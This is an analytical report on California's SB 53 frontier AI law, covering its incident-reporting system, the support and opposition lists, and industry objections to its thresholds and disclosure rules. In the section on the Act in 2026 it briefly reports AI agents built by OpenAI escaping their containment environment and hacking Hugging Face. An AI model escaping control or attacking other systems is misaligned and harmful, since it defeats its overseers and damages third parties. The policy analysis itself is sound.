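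The September amendments moved much of this work to the Office of Emergency Services. The Assembly's floor analysis estimated that office's costs in the low millions of dollars a year, plus a possibly significant sum to set up the reporting system. The Department of Justice would need at least a few hundred thousand dollars if it hired staff to bring cases. The change therefore probably saved the state little money. It also separated the office that reads the incident reports from the one that can sue.

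### The Act in 2026

Developers and members of the public can now report incidents through an online portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Large developers also use the portal to submit their summaries of internal risks. The Office of Emergency Services must review every incident report from a developer but can choose whether to review one from the public.

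The incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the office's first anonymised summary for the Legislature and the governor is not due until 2027. The Act also does not require the Attorney General to announce investigations, so a lack of public cases would not show that companies were complying.

One event in 2026 publicly tested the definition of a critical safety incident. AI agents built by OpenAI escaped the environment meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That reading looks correct if the hack injured nobody, because loss of control now counts only when it causes death or bodily injury.

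Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have accepted SB 1047 instead. But the July version of Wiener's SB 53 might have been enough. It covered loss of control that caused financial or property damage, so if the hack cost Hugging Face money, OpenAI would have had to report it.

Newsom has since moved towards stricter rules. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) linked the order to alarm over rogue AI incidents and said it revived parts of SB 1047. On 18 November, his office's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the next steps and referred to "mandatory safety standards and oversight". Mandatory standards would be a large change from the TFAIA, under which companies write their own.

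*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats the Act as a first step that should produce evidence for later policy. It says California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to strengthen the field of outside evaluation. Both recommendations concern parts of the bill that the Legislature cut in September 2025. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws that include incident reporting, so California's definition is no longer the only one developers have to follow.

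A federal law could displace California's rules in two ways. If Congress overrides state law on the subject, SB 53 no longer applies where the two conflict. The Office of Emergency Services can also accept a federal reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer could then choose to follow the federal standard, but California could still penalise a large developer that failed to meet that standard.

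## Who registered support or opposition, and how did the list change?

On 1 July, Clark listed 32 supporters of SB 53 and no opponents. By the Privacy Committee's hearing on 16 July, two business groups opposed the bill and four more opposed it unless Wiener amended it. They were reacting mainly to the transparency rules Wiener had added on 8 July. The list of supporters also grew, and by September it included Anthropic, the only large AI developer on any of the lists.

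### How organisations register a position

An organisation usually registers by writing to the committee. Bauer-Kahan said at the July hearing that her committee accepts written testimony through its website, according to the CalMatters transcript. People can also come to the microphone after the main witnesses and give their name, affiliation and position, which Senator Thomas Umberg called "me too testimony" at another hearing on CalMatters. Staff write the analysis before the hearing, so its list doesn't include positions first stated at the microphone.

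One letter can add several names to the lists. On 7 August 2025, for example, Encode (2025) and other organisations sent the Assembly Appropriations Committee a joint letter of support. The letter Clark quoted was also joint, from the sponsors and a coalition of supporters. A trade association with hundreds of member companies counts as one name, the same as a non-profit with three employees.

The lists also don't record private negotiation. Encode said the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments, according to Johnson's CalMatters summary of the bill, *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. Lobbying spending is recorded separately, in quarterly reports to California's Secretary of State. Those reports name the bills an organisation lobbied on but don't show how much it spent on any single bill, such as SB 53.

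### The supporters on 1 July

In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that proposes it or helps to write and promote it. SB 53 had three:

- Encode, an advocacy group that began as a youth organisation called Encode Justice;
- Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against the concentration of economic power and cared most about CalCompute;
- Secure AI Project, a non-profit that works on AI safety legislation.

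About half of the 32 names on Clark's list, as reproduced on CalMatters, are groups that work on AI safety or AI policy. Besides Encode and Secure AI Project, they include Redwood Research, the AI Futures Project and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley. The rest are more mixed:

- **Companies and funds:** at least five, including Elicit and Eon Systems, but no large AI developer.
- **Labour:** one union body, the District Council of Iron Workers.
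- **Children and girls:** the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego and All Girls Allowed.
- **Public bodies:** the University of California and the Little Hoover Commission.
- **Privacy, whistleblower and civic groups:** among them Oakland Privacy, the Signals Network and Indivisible's California network.

Both public bodies had a particular interest in CalCompute. Clark relied heavily on the commission's report without mentioning that the commission was a registered supporter. Its support appears only in the list at the end.

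The only other entry was the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, listed under "support if amended (to prior version)", which means it had offered to support an earlier text if it was changed. So "none on file" was accurate, but at least one industry group already wanted changes.

### The five lists compared

| List in 2025 | Support | Support if amended | Oppose unless amended | Oppose |
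|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Governmental Organization Committee, 25 March | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Senate floor, positions checked on 23 May | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Assembly Judiciary Committee, 1 July | 32 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Privacy Committee, 16 July | 40 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Privacy Committee, 11 September | 56 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

The last two support figures are slightly too high because both lists include Encode, Encode AI Corporation and Encode Justice, which appear to be one organisation. Counting them once leaves 38 supporters in July and 54 in September. Clark's list may also count one organisation twice, as "Safe AI Future" and "Secure AI Future", since only "Secure AI Future" appears in later lists.

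A missing name doesn't prove that an organisation changed its mind. The Little Hoover Commission is absent from both Privacy Committee lists, perhaps because the bill had grown well beyond the computing centre the Commission had recommended. But Johnson still named the Commission as a supporter in September.

The Assembly substantially amended SB 53 after the July hearing, so its rules required the bill to return to the committee, as Bauer-Kahan explains in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The September list exists only because of that return, and it repeats all 40 entries from July and adds 16. At least half of the new entries are groups for parents, children or young people, such as Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Young People's Alliance. The California Federation of Labor Unions also joined the list.

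Bennett warned in September that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions, because the latest amendments were less than a week old. This applies to supporters as well as opponents. An organisation that backed the bill in July, when it protected contractors and required audits, could still be listed as a supporter after the Legislature removed both provisions. His synopsis also named only two of the five outright opponents.

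The counts of supporters and opponents are a poor guide to their influence. In September, supporters outnumbered opponents six to one, but Bennett listed thirteen ways the Legislature had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns.

### Why opposition appeared in two weeks

The 8 July amendments required far more of companies than the earlier text had. The Chamber of Progress opposed the bill "based on its recent amendments". The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies, including the trade groups TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, sent what they called "initial views" on 12 July and said they expected that further amendments could address the problems.

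The trade groups' letter objected to protecting contractors as whistleblowers, though the bill had done so for months without any of them registering opposition. This suggests that the whistleblower provisions alone did not matter enough to them to oppose the bill, and that they raised all their objections once the transparency rules forced them to respond.

### Developer size or model risk?

On scope, the coalition mainly argued that the bill should cover risky models rather than large developers. It quoted Newsom's warning, in his veto of SB 1047, that smaller, specialised models might become as dangerous as the largest ones, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. It also argued that computing power is a bad measure of risk because it does not measure what a model can do and because the right threshold will soon change.

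The report by the governor's working group supported the coalition on this point. The group thought that computing thresholds, if used at all, might work best as a first filter for finding developers who deserve a closer look. It also cautioned against general measures of a developer's size, which could miss small companies with influential models and catch large companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. Wiener responded to the criticism of computing thresholds by adding a revenue test, but the group's caution about measures of size applies to that test too.

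In the letter quoted in Bennett's July analysis, the sponsors replied that the threshold of 10^26 operations covered only companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more on training. They said smaller companies would have no new burden, and the Attorney General could update the definition as the technology changed.

A better defence of the threshold is that developers can estimate computing power before they start training, but learn what a model can do mostly by testing it. A law based on capabilities would therefore need some other way to decide who must do the testing. The July text reflected part of this problem by requiring the Attorney General to consider whether developers could know in advance that the law would apply to them.

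The coalition correctly identified one flaw in the July text, which required a company that had trained a single model above the threshold to address all its foundation models in its safety protocol, if only to explain why it had left some out. In September, the Legislature limited the rules to models that themselves exceeded the threshold.

The coalition's September letter wrongly said that the bill covered models above the threshold of 10^26 operations only if their developers earned at least $500 million a year. Developers below that revenue figure still had some duties, such as reporting incidents. The letter's point does hold for a dangerous model trained with fewer operations by a company that has never passed the threshold, because the law does not cover that case at all.

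The Chamber of Progress made a plainer mistake in its July letter, which attacked an "arbitrary $100,000,000 compute cost threshold" that the 8 July text had replaced with a count of operations. The passage was probably left over from an earlier letter, because it said the threshold determined "eligibility for protections", which fits May's whistleblower bill better than July's transparency bill. Bennett printed it without a correction. A legislator could easily have confused the old threshold with the $100 million revenue threshold that Wiener was about to accept.

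Part of the Chamber of Progress's criticism is still valid despite the error. Any threshold based on computing power can include harmless models and miss dangerous ones, whether it is set in dollars or operations. Counting operations does, however, solve the problem of changing prices, which the letter also raised.

### Were the definitions too vague?

The Chamber of Progress called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and "overly expansive". Its concern was that a broad definition gave companies more to assess and publish. Two weeks earlier, Clark had criticised a similar definition as too narrow because it left employees exposed.

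The letter is unconvincing on the details. It said the definition covered cases where a model was "materially likely" to cause harm, a phrase not in the July text. It also said the definition lacked objective thresholds, although the text set figures for both casualties and damage.

The Chamber of Progress also feared that companies would face liability for abstract dangers such as a model evading human control. The section it cited required a developer only to describe how it tested for that danger. A developer could violate it by publishing no description, but not simply by having a model that posed the risk.

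The coalition's objections were more precise:

- The bill used three overlapping terms: "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "dangerous capability".
- The harm could come from a single incident or from a whole "scheme, or course of conduct", which made the definition much broader.
- The list of dangerous capabilities included assisting in a cyberattack, which ordinary software can do too.

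The last objection drew on the working group's idea of marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what people can already do with tools like search engines. Bennett thought the bill met this standard. He wrote that a search engine might lead somebody to information about deadly pathogens, while an advanced model could combine the information and guide that person through making a new one.

The September amendments gave the coalition much of what it wanted. They required the harm to come from a single incident, left out cyberattacks that a person directs, merged "dangerous capability" into the definition of catastrophic risk, and excluded risks from information that is already publicly available in a similar form. Excluding public information is sensible under the principle of marginal risk, since a model that repeats a textbook adds little danger. The cyberattack change goes further than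 that principle requires, because a model can greatly increase what a human attacker can do.

### Could the disclosures help attackers?

The July text required developers to describe "in specific detail" how they protected the weights of unreleased models. The coalition compared this to a bank publishing where its security cameras are and when it empties the vault. The Chamber of Progress added that rivals could learn business secrets from the reports and that attackers could exploit weaknesses the reports revealed.

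The bank comparison leaves out the bill's redaction rule. A developer could remove whatever was necessary to protect its cybersecurity, its trade secrets, public safety or national security. The Chamber of Progress thought that having to describe and justify each redaction might itself reveal too much, but the bill required this only as far as the reason for the redaction allowed. Under the same rule, the bank could have kept its camera positions secret. It would still have had to decide what to remove and defend that choice if the Attorney General challenged it, a real burden but a much smaller one than the letters implied.

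The Legislature nevertheless dropped the words "in specific detail" in September. It also let developers put the required information in the model cards they already publish with new models, much as the coalition had asked. It did not grant the coalition's request to let developers redact any confidential or proprietary information. Such redactions could have made the reports nearly useless.

The coalition also thought it unnecessary for large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of internal risks every three months, and it worried that criminals or foreign governments might steal them. Theft is a more serious concern, since one state office would hold sensitive information from several leading developers. The law requires the office to limit access to staff who need the information, but no rule can guarantee that hackers will be kept out. The coalition's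 claim that the working group had warned against "this level of disclosure" was less convincing. The passage it quoted advised care in disclosing specific vulnerabilities and said that general details of risks could be public, while these summaries are confidential.

The sponsors replied more broadly that most of the requirements matched what leading companies had already promised to do. Economic Security California Action's *California Assembly Passes SB 53, A World-Leading Advancement of AI Safety* (2025) also argued that fair rules help innovation and that a market controlled by a few giants harms it. It appealed to history to support this but gave no example.

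### The positions of AI companies

Anthropic influenced the bill before registering a position on it. On 7 July 2025, it published a proposal for transparency rules that mentioned a $100 million revenue threshold. Bennett cited the proposal when he explained why Wiener had agreed to add the same figure to the bill.

Anthropic was not on the 16 July list but had joined by 11 September. Its letter mentions the confidential summaries of internal risks, which entered the bill on 5 September, so Anthropic probably wrote it in the last week before the hearing. Anthropic said the bill would formalise practices that it and other leading developers already followed, and that without a law, competition might push companies to cut back on safety and disclosure.

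Anthropic's support is useful evidence against the claim that the rules were impractical, because the company would have to obey them. But Anthropic already publishes a safety policy, so it has little to lose from a law that makes its rivals do the same.

Johnson, writing after the Legislature passed the bill but before Newsom signed it, listed OpenAI with the business groups that opposed it and wanted a national policy instead. Anthropic also preferred federal rules but was willing to accept a state law while Congress had not agreed on any.

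Neither Privacy Committee list includes OpenAI, so a legislator who relied on the lists would have missed the opposition of one of the main companies the bill was meant to govern. Google, Meta and Microsoft are also absent, though trade associations often speak for companies that prefer not to register a position themselves.
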